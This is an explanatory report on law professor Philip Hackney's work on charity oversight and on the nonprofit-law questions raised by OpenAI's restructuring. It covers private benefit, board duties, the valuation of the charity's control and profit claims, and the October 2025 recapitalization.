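# Philip Hackney on OpenAI's restructuring and the law of charities

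## Philip Hackney and the dispute over OpenAI's structure

Philip Hackney is a law professor at the University of Pittsburgh who studies how the United States taxes and supervises nonprofit organizations. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is an unusual case for that body of law. Its founders set it up as a charity in 2015, and the charity went on to control a company that investors valued at $157 billion by October 2024. When OpenAI moved to reorganize on terms that investors would prefer, charity lawyers began to raise long-standing questions about whether the charity was keeping to its stated purpose, whether private people were gaining too much, what the charity should receive for anything it gave up, and who could sue if it received too little.

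Hackney ran a used and rare bookstore in Baton Rouge for seven years before he studied law at Louisiana State University (LSU). He then clerked for a federal appeals judge and worked on mergers and securities offerings at a Houston firm. He found his specialty, tax-exempt organizations, while taking a master's degree in tax at New York University, as he recalled in Pitt Law's *Faculty Spotlight*. From 2006 to 2011 he worked in the Office of Chief Counsel of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax agency's legal department. According to EACUBO's *Philip Hackney*, a speaker's profile, he oversaw the drafting of regulations on exempt organizations there, wrote briefs for the Tax Court and advised the Justice Department on briefs for other federal courts. The profile also lists the IRS Commissioner among the people he advised, while Pitt Law's *Phil Hackney* lists the commissioner of the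 division for tax-exempt and government entities, a less senior official. After leaving the IRS, he taught at LSU for seven years and moved to Pittsburgh in 2018.

### Hackney on charity oversight

The IRS became the main federal supervisor of charities more or less by accident, because Congress exempted them from the income tax in 1913 and somebody had to decide who qualified. Many scholars now think the agency does the job so badly that Congress should give it to a new federal bureau or a private self-regulatory body. In *Keep Charitable Oversight in the IRS*, Hackney (2024) accepts much of this criticism and thinks the states are failing too, but he opposes moving oversight out of the IRS. He argues that money entering a charity leaves the ordinary tax base, and that the IRS would struggle to enforce the income, estate and gift taxes if it could no longer track that money. He also expects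 a new agency to split the existing small budget rather than bring new funding, although the number of registered charities grew from about 910,000 in 2002 to 1.48 million in 2022. He would rather reduce the number of organizations the IRS supervises by ending charitable tax benefits for groups whose claim to them he finds weak, such as hospitals and private foundations.

The argument depends heavily on a forecast about Congress, and Hackney is not entirely consistent about it. He calls Congress unwilling to pay for oversight, yet hopes that it may someday fund the IRS properly. His position also reflects a view about democracy, in which charities are part of a civil society that must stay independent of both the state and economic power. OpenAI's critics worry about the same boundary between charity and business, though Hackney does not connect his general theory to their case in the article's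 argument.

Hackney's earlier article, *Charitable Organization Oversight* (2015), bears on how much the law can settle in advance. It starts by distinguishing rules from standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55, decides a case before anyone acts, while a standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, leaves the decision to an official or judge afterwards. Rules catch some conduct that lawmakers never meant to forbid and miss some that they did. This is a serious defect in fields where the facts are complicated and technology keeps changing the activity, and Hackney thinks charity is one of them. But he also sees reasons to favor rules, because there are so many charities, they hold a lot of money, many lack legal expertise, and the IRS does little enforcement.

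Hackney argues that Congress should mostly write standards and that the IRS, which sees the cases daily, should fill them in with rules. He wants the agency to use revenue rulings, which are short official interpretations that it can revise more easily than full regulations. He makes exceptions for simple procedural requirements, for specific acts common to all charities, and for cases where Congress wants to remove a whole class of organizations from charitable status. He concedes that this leaves a lot of discretion with unelected officials, and he relies on Congress, the president and the courts to check it.

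Most of the law that applies to OpenAI consists of standards, which may be one reason competent lawyers could disagree about whether its restructuring was allowed.

### The record of his comments on OpenAI

Hackney reportedly commented on the restructuring in the press and on the Nonprofit Law Prof Blog, where law professors discuss nonprofit law. A search found no post, interview or quotation with his name, a date and an outlet. The comments may well exist, because the search did not cover the blog's older archive on the hosting service Typepad or the *Chronicle of Philanthropy*, and it did not establish whether Yahoo Finance carried any. The recent posts in LexBlog's *Nonprofit Law Prof Blog* listing deal with other subjects. Hackney was not among the seven editors whom TaxProf Blog (2007) named when the site began. Pitt Law identifies him as a founding member of a different blog, the Surly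 Subgroup.

Other scholars' views are better documented than Hackney's, but should not be attributed to him. Beaty (2024), in *OpenAI may have exceeded the limits of its split corporate structure*, an Associated Press report, quoted Jill Horwitz, a law professor at UCLA, and Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer in private practice. Two Bloomberg Law articles show the range of opinion. Chan Loui and Horwitz, in *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification*, argued that a charity may abandon its purpose only in extraordinary circumstances and that OpenAI's were not extraordinary. Darryll Jones, one of the two founding editors of the Nonprofit Law Prof Blog, wrote in *OpenAI Case Shows Complexity of Navigating Nonprofit Conversions* that the deal would probably survive legal challenge if independent experts valued the assets and anyone with a stake in the buyer stayed out of the charity's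 side of the decision.

### Charities, tax exemption and public benefit corporations

American lawyers have never agreed on a single definition of charity. The list of charitable purposes they use comes from the old law of charitable trusts and covers the relief of poverty, education, religion, health, government purposes and other purposes that benefit the community. Most American charities, including OpenAI's, are nonprofit corporations. Like a business corporation, a nonprofit has directors, employees, contracts and a bank account, and it may charge for what it does and end the year with a surplus.

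A charity cannot distribute its surplus to owners, a rule that economists and lawyers call the nondistribution constraint. It has no shareholders, so nobody has a right to its profits or to what is left if it closes. Its charitable assets, meaning everything of value that it holds, must stay devoted to charitable purposes. This arrangement gives the public some reason to trust the charity, but it also removes the people who would normally watch the managers. A shareholder who thinks that directors are giving the company away has money at stake and a right to sue. Hackney points out in his 2024 article that a charity has no such group, and he thinks its managers are more likely to misbehave as a result. The states have traditionally left the job of watching them to their attorneys general.

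Section 501(c)(3) of the federal tax code exempts charities from income tax, and a separate section lets donors deduct their gifts. In return, a charity must be "organized and operated exclusively" for charitable purposes. Despite the word "exclusively," a charity may pursue other aims if they are insubstantial, and it may pay its staff reasonable salaries even though the staff benefit. But the Supreme Court held in 1945 that a single substantial non-charitable purpose destroys the exemption, however many charitable purposes the organization also has. Most charities must also file an annual return that anyone can read.

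The exemption comes with two limits on private gain. The ban on private inurement stops a charity's earnings or assets from going to its insiders. It is absolute, and in Hackney's account one penny is enough to break it. The limit on private benefit covers gain to any private party, insider or not, but allows gain that is incidental to the charity's work.

A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a public benefit named in its charter. Unlike a charity, it has owners, may pay them dividends, and is not tax-exempt. Suppose a charity and a PBC both exist to develop safe AI, and each ends the year with a $10 million surplus. The charity must keep the money for that purpose, while the PBC's directors may pay it to shareholders after weighing the public benefit. Changing from a charity to a PBC therefore changes who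 may profit, even if the mission statement stays the same.

Nothing stops a charity from owning shares in a for-profit company, though, or from controlling one. OpenAI made use of that.

### OpenAI in 2015 and after 2019

The founders incorporated OpenAI as a nonprofit in Delaware and applied to the IRS for exemption in September 2016. Its stated purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology. In later tax filings, OpenAI described its mission as building general-purpose AI that safely benefits humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits* quotes the charter, under which the corporation is not organized for anyone's private gain and its property is "irrevocably dedicated" to its purpose. A charity in this form could accept gifts but had no shares to sell.

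That became a problem as the cost of developing AI models rose. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. Horwitz, Aprill and Chan Loui (2024) describe the result as a set of interlocking entities. In outline, the charity owned a management company, which ran the for-profit. Investors bought a claim on future profits but not control. The charity's board remained in charge of the whole, and the company was supposed to put the mission ahead of profit.

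The investors' claim was also capped. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they had put in, as Chan Loui explained in the online magazine *ProMarket*, and anything above the caps would go to the charity. Someone who invested $10 million, for example, could receive up to $1 billion. If OpenAI became enormously profitable, most of the gain might therefore go to the charity.

Until the company reaches a cap that high, however, an investor with capped returns has much the same motives as an ordinary shareholder. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, noted that the staff who threatened to quit during the leadership crisis of November 2023 also had an interest in cashing in on a valuation of $80 billion to $90 billion. The design therefore depended on a board that held no shares and was willing to overrule nearly everyone who held them.

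OpenAI kept that board in place when it restructured in October 2025, and the for-profit became a PBC under the charity's control. The extent of that control is disputed. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring, found that under the old arrangement the charity controlled the management of the business and the mission came before profit throughout. Under the new one, it found, this is true only of decisions on safety and security, although the charity also keeps the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors. Another critical site, *OpenAI Report Card*, counted nine of the charity's eleven directors who also sat on the PBC's board as of October 2026. Both groups oppose the deal, but neither denies that the charity is formally in control.

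### Timeline

- 2015: The founders set up OpenAI as a nonprofit with the mission of building safe and beneficial AI.
- 2019: OpenAI creates a for-profit subsidiary to help pay for model development, as Fortune (2024) recounts.
- November 17, 2023: The charity's board fires the chief executive, Sam Altman, in a virtual meeting that Fortune (2024) describes; he returns within days.
- December 2024: OpenAI proposes to turn the for-profit into a PBC that the charity would no longer control.
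- May 5, 2025: OpenAI announces that the charity will stay in control after all, a change that Not For Private Gain (2025) calls a possible "step in the right direction."
- October 28, 2025: Delaware's attorney general issues a Statement of No Objection to the revised plan, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The charity takes the name OpenAI Foundation and holds a stake that Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, puts at 26%.
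- May 2026: Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, loses his lawsuit against it because he sued too late, which leaves open whether OpenAI breached its charitable mission.

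## The board's duty to the mission and the limits on private benefit

The nonprofit's directors had first responsibility for holding OpenAI to its purpose. In November 2023 they fired Sam Altman, partly because they thought they could no longer supervise him, but they took him back within days.

### The firing and return of Sam Altman

The board announced that Altman had not been consistently candid with it. In a May 2026 letter to Altman, the House Oversight Committee (2026) cited news reports that the directors had known little about his personal investments and could not tell how he might gain from deals made for OpenAI. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company, in a statement that the advocacy group Public Citizen quoted to California's attorney general.

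The directors did not need anyone's permission to remove Altman. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI but had no seat on the board, which could "essentially take decisions unilaterally," as Karen Brenner of New York University's business school told Fortune (2023). But Microsoft's chief executive offered Altman a job, and almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless he returned. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, attributes his return to Microsoft and to a workforce that the board could not replace.

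Directors of a Delaware corporation owe it a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to put its interests ahead of their own. In a business, these duties mainly benefit shareholders. In Oberly v. Kirby (1991), the leading Delaware case on charities, the state's supreme court judged a family foundation's directors by corporate law rather than the stricter law of trusts, and it was unwilling to second-guess decisions that looked valid on their face. But it also held that the people who run a charity owe it something more than ordinary directors owe a business: they must further the limited purpose it was created for and safeguard what it owns.

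OpenAI's directors therefore owed their loyalty to the nonprofit and its purpose, not to Microsoft or the staff. In *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz defended the board on this ground. Most of the directors who removed Altman had no stake in the for-profit entities, and if they could not tell whether he was advancing the charity's purposes, acting on that concern was part of their job. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) likewise saw no sign that any director stood to gain personally. It was less sure whether the law let the board put the interests of "all of humanity" first, because these are hard to determine. According to the employees' open letter, the board had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with" the mission.

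That remark is easier to defend under Oberly than it sounds, because the company was only a means to the charity's purpose. But its interest in the company was nearly all the charity owned. Directors who let the company collapse would have had to explain how they were protecting the charity's assets, and what would become of the mission once the staff had moved to Microsoft.

The duty of care concerns how the board made its decision. Andrew Steinberg told Beaty that regulators mostly look at a board's process rather than whether it made the best choice, and that they often defer to directors with no financial conflict. At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, witnesses accused the board of following bad legal advice when it fired Altman, though Atkins (2026) reported that experts thought poor governance was the more likely cause. Delaware courts generally find a breach of this duty only when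 directors were grossly negligent, so a badly planned firing is not necessarily unlawful.

It is harder to say whether the threats justified the reversal. A director could honestly have reasoned that if the staff left, the same research would continue inside a company with no charitable duty, and the charity would be left with very little. Rehiring Altman would then have been less harmful to the mission. Jones (2026), in *Public Benefit and Private Profit*, thinks the directors had no choice. On this reasoning, the board could consider the threats as evidence of what would happen to the mission, but it could not give way simply because the investors and employees wanted to protect their money.

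Critics think the money decided the outcome. Public Citizen argued that replacing a board for doing its core job suggested that the nonprofit was the subordinate partner. OpenAI's lawyers rejected the criticism in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), writing that there was "zero support" for the claim that the employees had acted out of financial interest. They also listed later improvements, including five new independent directors, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline. Many employees may have both believed in Altman and wanted to sell their shares, so their motives cannot really be separated, but the legal question concerns the directors' reasons rather than the employees'.

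### Private inurement and private benefit

The crisis also showed how much private wealth depended on a charity's decisions. The two limits on private gain, inurement and private benefit, both apply here and are easy to confuse. Benjamin Leff, a scholar of nonprofit law who wrote about Musk's first lawsuit in *ProMarket*, thinks people must distinguish them to understand what nonprofit law does.

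Private benefit that involves insiders is called private inurement, and the IRS can revoke a charity's exemption for it. Since 1996, the IRS has also been able to tax the people involved under section 4958 of the tax code.

Suppose a charity pays its chief executive $3 million for work worth $2 million, an excess of $1 million. The executive owes a tax of 25% of the excess, or $250,000, and must also return the $1 million with interest. An executive who does not return it in time owes a further 200%, or $2 million. Directors who knowingly approved the payment owe 10%, or $100,000, but the statute caps their combined liability at $20,000 for each transaction. The penalties therefore fall mostly on the person who took the money. They apply to public charities, and Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* why the OpenAI Foundation still counts as one.

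The standard example of private benefit without gain to insiders is American Campaign Academy v. Commissioner, which the US Tax Court decided in 1989. The academy trained people to work on political campaigns, and almost all its graduates went to work for Republican candidates. Nobody showed that its insiders were enriching themselves, and the students were a legitimate group to educate. The court still denied the academy tax exemption because the training substantially benefited Republican organizations and candidates, which the court treated as private parties.

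The IRS has no penalty tax for private benefit. It can only revoke the charity's exemption, and Leff notes that it can do so only if the benefit is quite substantial. Revocation would also penalize the wrong party, because the charity would lose its tax status while the outsiders kept their gains. Leff defends treating insiders and outsiders differently. He argues that insiders are deciding about their own money, while independent directors can usually be trusted to decide what a charity should give outsiders in return for their help.

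Altman is plainly an insider at OpenAI because he is chief executive and sits on the board. Leff argues that Microsoft is not an insider because it is an investor without formal control, so its profits cannot be inurement. He is probably right, but this is less certain than he makes it sound. The statutory test covers anyone in a position to exercise "substantial influence" over the charity, and critics of the November 2023 reversal could argue that Microsoft showed it had such influence.

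Insiders stand to gain large sums. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, told Beaty in 2024 that the directors had discussed giving Altman equity but had decided nothing. The House committee's letter cites a report that a co-founder of OpenAI had disclosed a stake of nearly $30 billion. Whether a stake of that size is excessive depends largely on what it was worth when the company granted it and what the recipient did in return. Providing the benefit through a subsidiary does not avoid section 4958, which covers benefits that a charity provides indirectly.

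For investors and ordinary employees, the question is whether their gain was incidental. IRS lawyers usually ask whether the gain was an unavoidable by-product of the charitable work and whether it was small compared with the public benefit. OpenAI has a good case on the first point, because it could not have paid for its computing power with donations. The second question is nearly impossible to answer. Returns in the hundreds of billions of dollars are large by any ordinary measure, but a charity that expects its technology to benefit all of humanity can claim an even larger public benefit. In the terms of Hackney's 2015 article, the penalty rates are rules and "incidental" is a standard, and officials have a lot of discretion in applying that standard to a case as unusual as OpenAI's.

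### Who must control a venture with investors

The IRS once objected to charities taking on profit-seeking partners at all. It lost that argument in 1980, when the Tax Court let a nonprofit theater company finance a play by selling shares in the production to investors. The current test developed from hospital deals in the 1990s, when struggling nonprofit hospitals were merging their operations with for-profit chains.

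In Revenue Ruling 98-15, the IRS compared two hypothetical hospital ventures. In the one it approved, the charity chose three of the five board members, the governing documents put the community's health ahead of profit, each side's returns were proportional to its contribution, and an unrelated company managed the hospital. In the other, the two sides chose equal numbers of board members, nothing required the venture to put charitable purposes first, and a subsidiary of the for-profit partner ran the hospital. A charity that entered the second venture would lose its exemption.

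A federal appeals court applied similar reasoning to a real partnership in St. David's v. United States (2003). St. David's, a hospital charity in Texas, appointed half of the partnership's board, so it could block decisions but could not make them alone. It could also dissolve the partnership if its partner, the HCA chain, strayed from the charitable purpose. The court saw reason to doubt that St. David's would use that right, because dissolution would have hurt the charity badly. The court sent the case back for trial, and a jury found for St. David's.

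OpenAI's capped-profit company does better than the approved hospital on formal control. The nonprofit's board governed the whole enterprise, and OpenAI's own executives ran the company day to day. Microsoft never had more than a nonvoting observer, who left in July 2024. OpenAI also told investors that its duty to the mission came before any obligation to make a profit, and the operating agreement advised them to view their investments "in the spirit of a donation."

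It is more doubtful that the investors' returns pass the test. Jones thinks the cap on returns was "theoretical, at best," and that the arrangement looked much like ordinary venture capital. He calculates that Microsoft could have received up to $1.3 trillion, 100 times its $13 billion investment. That is an upper limit, because the 100-fold cap was for the first investors, but his point holds even at a much lower multiple. However, Revenue Ruling 98-15 sets no maximum return, so a generous cap does not fail the test by itself.

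Leff and Jones disagree about whether the board could use its powers. Leff sees the firing as the clearest evidence that it could, since the directors removed the chief executive over Microsoft's obvious objection. He admits that their rapid change of course casts doubt on the structure, but still thinks the existing law is the right approach. Jones concludes that the charity had legal control but Microsoft had the more potent economic control. Matt Levine, a Bloomberg columnist whom Fortune quoted during the crisis, similarly said that the board had all the governance rights but the investors had the money.

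OpenAI seems to have passed the test as lawyers usually apply it, but St. David's gives critics a serious argument that they apply it too formally. The power to fire Altman resembled the hospital's power to dissolve its partnership. Each charity held its power on paper, but using it threatened to destroy what the charity owned. Doubts about the test go beyond OpenAI. Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk's lawsuit could be the least of OpenAI's problems*, reported that four senators had sought a crackdown on these hospital arrangements in 2023, after a study found that three in four nonprofit clinics spent less on charitable care than they received in tax exemptions.

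The conversion to a PBC in October 2025 probably made the test less important. Tax law treats a partner as carrying on the partnership's activities itself, but it does not generally treat a shareholder that way. This treatment of partners is why the IRS cares who controls a joint venture. The limit on private benefit still applies to what the OpenAI Foundation does with its own assets, including the exchange of its old rights for shares.

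### The 2016 application and the dispute over tax status

OpenAI described a very different organization from today's when it applied for its tax exemption. Its plans included training an AI agent to play a wide variety of games and building a robot to do housework, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. The IRS approved the application in about two months.

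| What OpenAI told the IRS in 2016 | What it did later |
|---|---|
| It did not plan joint ventures with for-profit organizations | It created a for-profit company in 2019 and took billions of dollars from Microsoft |
| It did not plan to play any role in developing commercial products | It released ChatGPT in 2022 and built a business on it |
| It would make its research freely available and share its software under open-source licenses | It withheld the full technical details of GPT-4, as Hetzner notes |
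| It intended to keep the intellectual property it developed | It moved certain assets to the for-profit in 2019, and Microsoft received an exclusive license, according to Jones |

These were statements of intention, and a charity may change its plans. Steinberg saw nothing wrong with the changes, because OpenAI had reported them on its annual returns. OpenAI's spokesperson said the mission had stayed the same and that products, many of them free, were the best way to carry it out. But a charity can rely on its exemption letter only while the facts remain materially as the charity described them to the IRS. The 2016 approval therefore gives little protection to a structure the IRS had not seen, and OpenAI has to defend that structure on its merits.

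The charity's founding document is a better guide to its obligations than the application, and it is less strict. Under the original certificate of incorporation, OpenAI would "seek to open source technology for the public when applicable." Leff argues that if Musk had wanted to stop the directors from deciding how open to be, the founders should have written an explicit restriction. By 2025 the stated purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, benefits humanity. Not For Private Gain (2025) stressed that building AGI is not the mission. Commercial success in building it would not prove that the charity was fulfilling its mission.

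In April 2025 a coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations alleged in the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition to Attorney General re OpenAI* (2025) that the charity was violating its federal tax-exempt status. They asked California's attorney general to have its assets go to independent nonprofits. OpenAI replied in May that it had always operated exclusively for its charitable purpose. It argued that private gains for employees and investors were not a violation because it needed to offer them to attract talent and capital, and because the nonprofit remained in control. It compared itself to the Mozilla Foundation, whose for-profit subsidiary makes the Firefox browser and has done business with Google and Yahoo.

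The comparison supports only part of the argument. Mozilla shows that a charity may own a large commercial business, which few charity lawyers would dispute. But the foundation owns all of that business, and Google and Yahoo were its commercial partners, not shareholders. OpenAI's difficulty is that outsiders own claims on the profits, and OpenAI did not explain in its letter why gains on that scale should count as incidental.

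Jones is more sympathetic to OpenAI on the general principle. Charities may make even enormous profits if they come from good works, and he notes that Harvard could not be tax-exempt otherwise. Profit and mission "aren't necessarily mutually exclusive," he told Hetzner, and when they do conflict, the law requires only that the mission take precedence. Horwitz agrees about conflicts, though she is much more critical of what OpenAI did.

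Jones doubts that investors will tolerate that priority for long. He points out that they insisted on removing the profit cap even though they might never have reached it. OpenAI's letter partly supports him. According to the letter, many potential investors had declined to join the company's recent funding rounds because of its structure, and those who did invest had made their money conditional on changing it.

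## What the charity owned and what giving up control was worth

OpenAI's investors wanted conventional shares. To offer them, the company had to remove the cap on profits, and in December 2024 it also proposed to end the charity's control of the business. The profits above the cap and the right to control the company both belonged to the charity, so each change would take something valuable from it.

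### Why a conversion is a sale

An ordinary business usually keeps the same owners when it changes its legal form. A charity has no owners, and its assets must stay devoted to charitable purposes. Charities may merge or contract, Jones wrote in November 2024, but "they can never convert to something other than a charity." A so-called conversion is legally a sale, in which a company buys the charity's assets at fair market value and the money stays in the charitable sector. If the original organization becomes the for-profit, it generally pays another charity, as Beaty explained. OpenAI's nonprofit was going to survive, but some experts thought the for-profit side would still have to pay it full price for anything the nonprofit gave up.

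Suppose a charity sells a clinic worth $50 million to a company for $10 million. The company's shareholders gain $40 million that the charity could have spent on health care. Requiring a fair price prevents that loss and keeps the charity from giving the buyer a private benefit.

Regulators applied the requirement to very large deals in the 1990s, when nonprofit health insurers became for-profit companies. Horwitz and colleagues point to the Blue Cross conversion, which produced $3.2 billion for charity. The California deals created foundations such as the California Endowment, whose boards were separate from the companies that generated the money, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). The coalition behind the San Francisco Foundation petition wanted the same for OpenAI.

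An insurer is easier to price than OpenAI, though, because it has steady premiums and competitors whose shares trade publicly. A person who knew about OpenAI's deliberations told the Financial Times, "There's no real precedent for this" (The Irish Times, *OpenAI struggles to price Microsoft stake in deal to become for-profit company*, 2025). Fair market value is a standard in Hackney's sense, since somebody has to appraise the facts to arrive at a number.

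It also assumes that the buyer and seller bargain separately. A former OpenAI employee quoted in the Financial Times report doubted that any process could remove the board's conflict of interest, because the board would want to pay the nonprofit as little cash as it could justify. Axios' *OpenAI's chairman wrestles with the company's future* (2024) reports that Bret Taylor, the board's chair, promised to seek more independence and resources for the nonprofit. But his board was also responsible for the company's plans to raise money.

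### The charity's assets

The nonprofit's tax return for 2023 listed net assets of $21 million, which Hetzner described as the absolute minimum the for-profit would have to provide. That figure was a poor guide to the value of controlling a $157 billion company, because balance sheets mostly record past receipts and costs.

The claim on profits above the caps might have been worth a great deal or nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that all the caps together came to $300 billion. If the company eventually paid out $300 billion, the investors and employees would take all of it. If it paid out $1 trillion, the charity would receive $700 billion. An ordinary 26% shareholding, roughly what the charity ended up with, would bring in $78 billion in the first case and $260 billion in the second. The old claim would be worth more than the shares only if the total payout exceeded about $405 billion.

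The old claim therefore worked like a stock option, which pays only if the price passes a certain level. Its value depended on the chance of enormous success, and OpenAI had been telling everyone that its technology would transform the world. Jones told Hetzner that this would make it difficult for the company "to lowball the price."

The intellectual property is harder to trace. The nonprofit could not resell what it had already transferred to the for-profit in 2019, although regulators could still ask whether it had received enough at the time. According to Not For Private Gain, the old arrangement also gave the nonprofit ownership of AGI once OpenAI developed it. Appraisers have no method for pricing a right to that future technology.

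The charity's remaining asset was its control of the for-profit. Buyers often pay extra for a controlling stake because it lets them run the company. Robert Weissman, the president of Public Citizen, thought the premium here should be 20% of the for-profit's value, or more than $30 billion.

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout* shows where such a premium could come from. In his example, OpenAI is worth $30 billion under its awkward nonprofit governance and would be worth $100 billion without it. A new company with no assets offers the nonprofit 40% of its shares in exchange for OpenAI. Once the deal closes, the nonprofit's shares are worth $40 billion, a gain of $10 billion, and the buyer's side has the other $60 billion. Any price between $30 billion and $100 billion would leave both sides richer. Appraisal alone cannot determine how they should split the $70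 billion gain, so the split depends on bargaining, which is why the conflict of interest mattered so much.

Part of the extra $70 billion might also exist only because the new owners could put profit ahead of the mission. Rose Chan Loui made a related point on the podcast 80,000 Hours: the nonprofit would lose its inside position for guiding the company's work, and a sum of money could hardly compensate for that. Valuation experts could not even tell whether the nonprofit was owed closer to $1 billion or $100 billion, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?*

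### The December 2024 plan and the charity's purpose

Under the December 2024 plan, a public benefit corporation would run OpenAI's business. The nonprofit would own shares in it and hire its own staff to fund charitable work in fields such as health care and education (Fortune, 2025). Much of the public argument was about whether the nonprofit would get enough shares. But a lifeboat charity that sells all its boats can't rescue anyone, even if it gets an excellent price. Likewise, if the nonprofit served its purpose by controlling OpenAI, a fair price would not have been enough to justify selling that control.

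A charity's directors cannot freely choose a new purpose for assets it already holds. Courts apply a doctrine called cy pres, from a French phrase meaning "as near as possible." Chan Loui explained that the purpose can change only if carrying it out has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful, and the assets must then go to something reasonably close to the original aim. The classic American case, decided in 1867, concerned a bequest for ending slavery. The country had by then abolished slavery, so a Massachusetts court redirected the money to helping the people who had been freed.

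OpenAI's purpose, to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, has not become obsolete in that way. If anything, progress in AI has made it more pressing. Chan Loui and Horwitz argued that even after a sale, the nonprofit would have to keep this purpose and become independent of the company. General grants for schools and hospitals would be charitable, but they are very different from supervising the development of AGI.

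OpenAI denied that it was abandoning anything. It argued that developing AGI would take far more capital than its founders had imagined, and that raising the capital served the mission. Jones summarized this as a claim that OpenAI could not achieve the public good without more private profit than tax exemption allows. The argument has some merit, because a charity that controls a company far behind its competitors may have little influence on how AGI turns out. OpenAI could also have argued that its old structure had become impracticable.

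But this is mainly an argument for changing how OpenAI raised money. It does not explain why the charity had to give up control, unless investors would otherwise have refused to put in money. Building AGI is also not the mission in itself. More capital helps the company build it, while control lets the charity delay or refuse a product that would do harm.

In Chicago Booth's podcast *Profit or Purpose?*, one of the hosts raised the possibility that a PBC could adopt the nonprofit's purpose. Even if the wording were identical, the PBC's directors would still have to balance that purpose against shareholders' interests.

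OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax return for 2024, as The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* pointed out. A tax return cannot amend the purpose in a charity's certificate of incorporation, so the omission is at most evidence of OpenAI's priorities.

### Musk's bid

On February 10, 2025, Elon Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, an offer that 80,000 Hours' *Emergency pod* discussed with Chan Loui. Press reports had said OpenAI was planning to pay about $37.5 billion. The board rejected the bid within days, and Taylor said OpenAI was not for sale.

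The board was probably entitled to refuse Musk's offer. Directors who sell control of an ordinary company must usually get the best price for shareholders, but a charity's directors may turn down the highest bidder if the sale would harm its purpose. Musk also owned a competitor, xAI, and might have been willing to overpay to obstruct OpenAI, so his offer was not reliable evidence of fair market value.

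The bid still made the board's position awkward. Fortune noted that after turning it down, OpenAI's executives could find it hard to justify paying the nonprofit less. If control mattered too much to the mission to sell for $97.4 billion, the board also needed a reason to let OpenAI's own for-profit have it for less than half that amount.

| Price or estimate | What it covered | Value of the whole company | Share of that value |
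|---|---|---|---|
| Weissman's premium, over $30 billion | Loss of control only | $157 billion (October 2024) | 20% |
| Reported plan, about $37.5 billion | The nonprofit's interests, including control | $157 billion | about 24% |
| Musk's bid, $97.4 billion | The nonprofit's assets, including control | $157 billion | about 62% |
| Final stake, about $130 billion | Shares, with formal control kept | $500 billion (October 2025) | about 26% |

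The percentages are rough because the company's value was rising quickly. According to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2025), OpenAI was reporting a value of $300 billion by May 2025, about three times Musk's bid.

### The May 2025 decision

The May 2025 decision kept the nonprofit in control, but the company would still become a PBC and remove the cap on profits. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman called the PBC "a more understandable structure" and said easier access to capital would help with acquisitions. The nonprofit would become a major shareholder, but OpenAI did not say how many shares it would get.

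The meaning of "control" was also unclear. Suppose six more months of safety tests on a new model would cost investors $1 billion. Under the old arrangement, the nonprofit managed the business and could order the delay, because the mission came before profit. In an ordinary PBC, the directors would weigh the investors' loss against the public benefit. The nonprofit could replace directors it disagreed with, but it could not make the decision itself.

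Not For Private Gain objected in its May letter that the revised plan did not adequately protect the legal duty to put the mission first. Under the plan, AGI would no longer belong to the nonprofit by default. The letter also listed as unknown whether OpenAI would keep a majority of independent directors and its "stop-and-assist" commitment, a promise to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI policy adviser who had led a petition against the conversion, told the Associated Press, in a report TribLive carried, that OpenAI's founders had started from the premise that the interests of the public and shareholders might diverge.

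Michael Dorff, a scholar of business law, was more hopeful about the PBC form. In *OpenAI must remain accountable to the public and its charitable purpose*, he and his co-author argued that OpenAI should write its commitments into the new company's charter, which would make them public and durable.

### The October 2025 terms

The completed deal gave the OpenAI Foundation about 26% of the PBC, worth roughly $130 billion. Microsoft received about 27%, worth $135 billion according to *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* (Lovely, 2025). Both figures imply a company worth $500 billion. Newsday reported that current and former employees had sold $6.6 billion of shares to investors at the same valuation earlier in October. Those shares made up only about 1.3% of the company, so a fairly small sale supported the valuation of the whole.

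The foundation's stake was worth a third more than Musk's bid and over three times its value under the reported plan. But most of the increase came from the company's rising value, since the charity's share rose only from about 24% to 26%. The main improvement over the December plan was that the charity also kept formal control.

The $130 billion figure leaves out what the charity gave up, above all its claim on profits beyond the caps. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that most of OpenAI's future profits had belonged to the nonprofit and that the deal underpaid it by more than $250 billion. His estimate depends on OpenAI's profits far exceeding the caps and on investors continuing to fund the company with the caps in place, which OpenAI maintained they would not do. If OpenAI was right, the old claim was worth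 much less than Mowshowitz thought, though the investors who refused to accept the caps also stood to gain from removing them. The foundation did receive a warrant, a right to additional shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, which preserves some of its interest in an extreme success.

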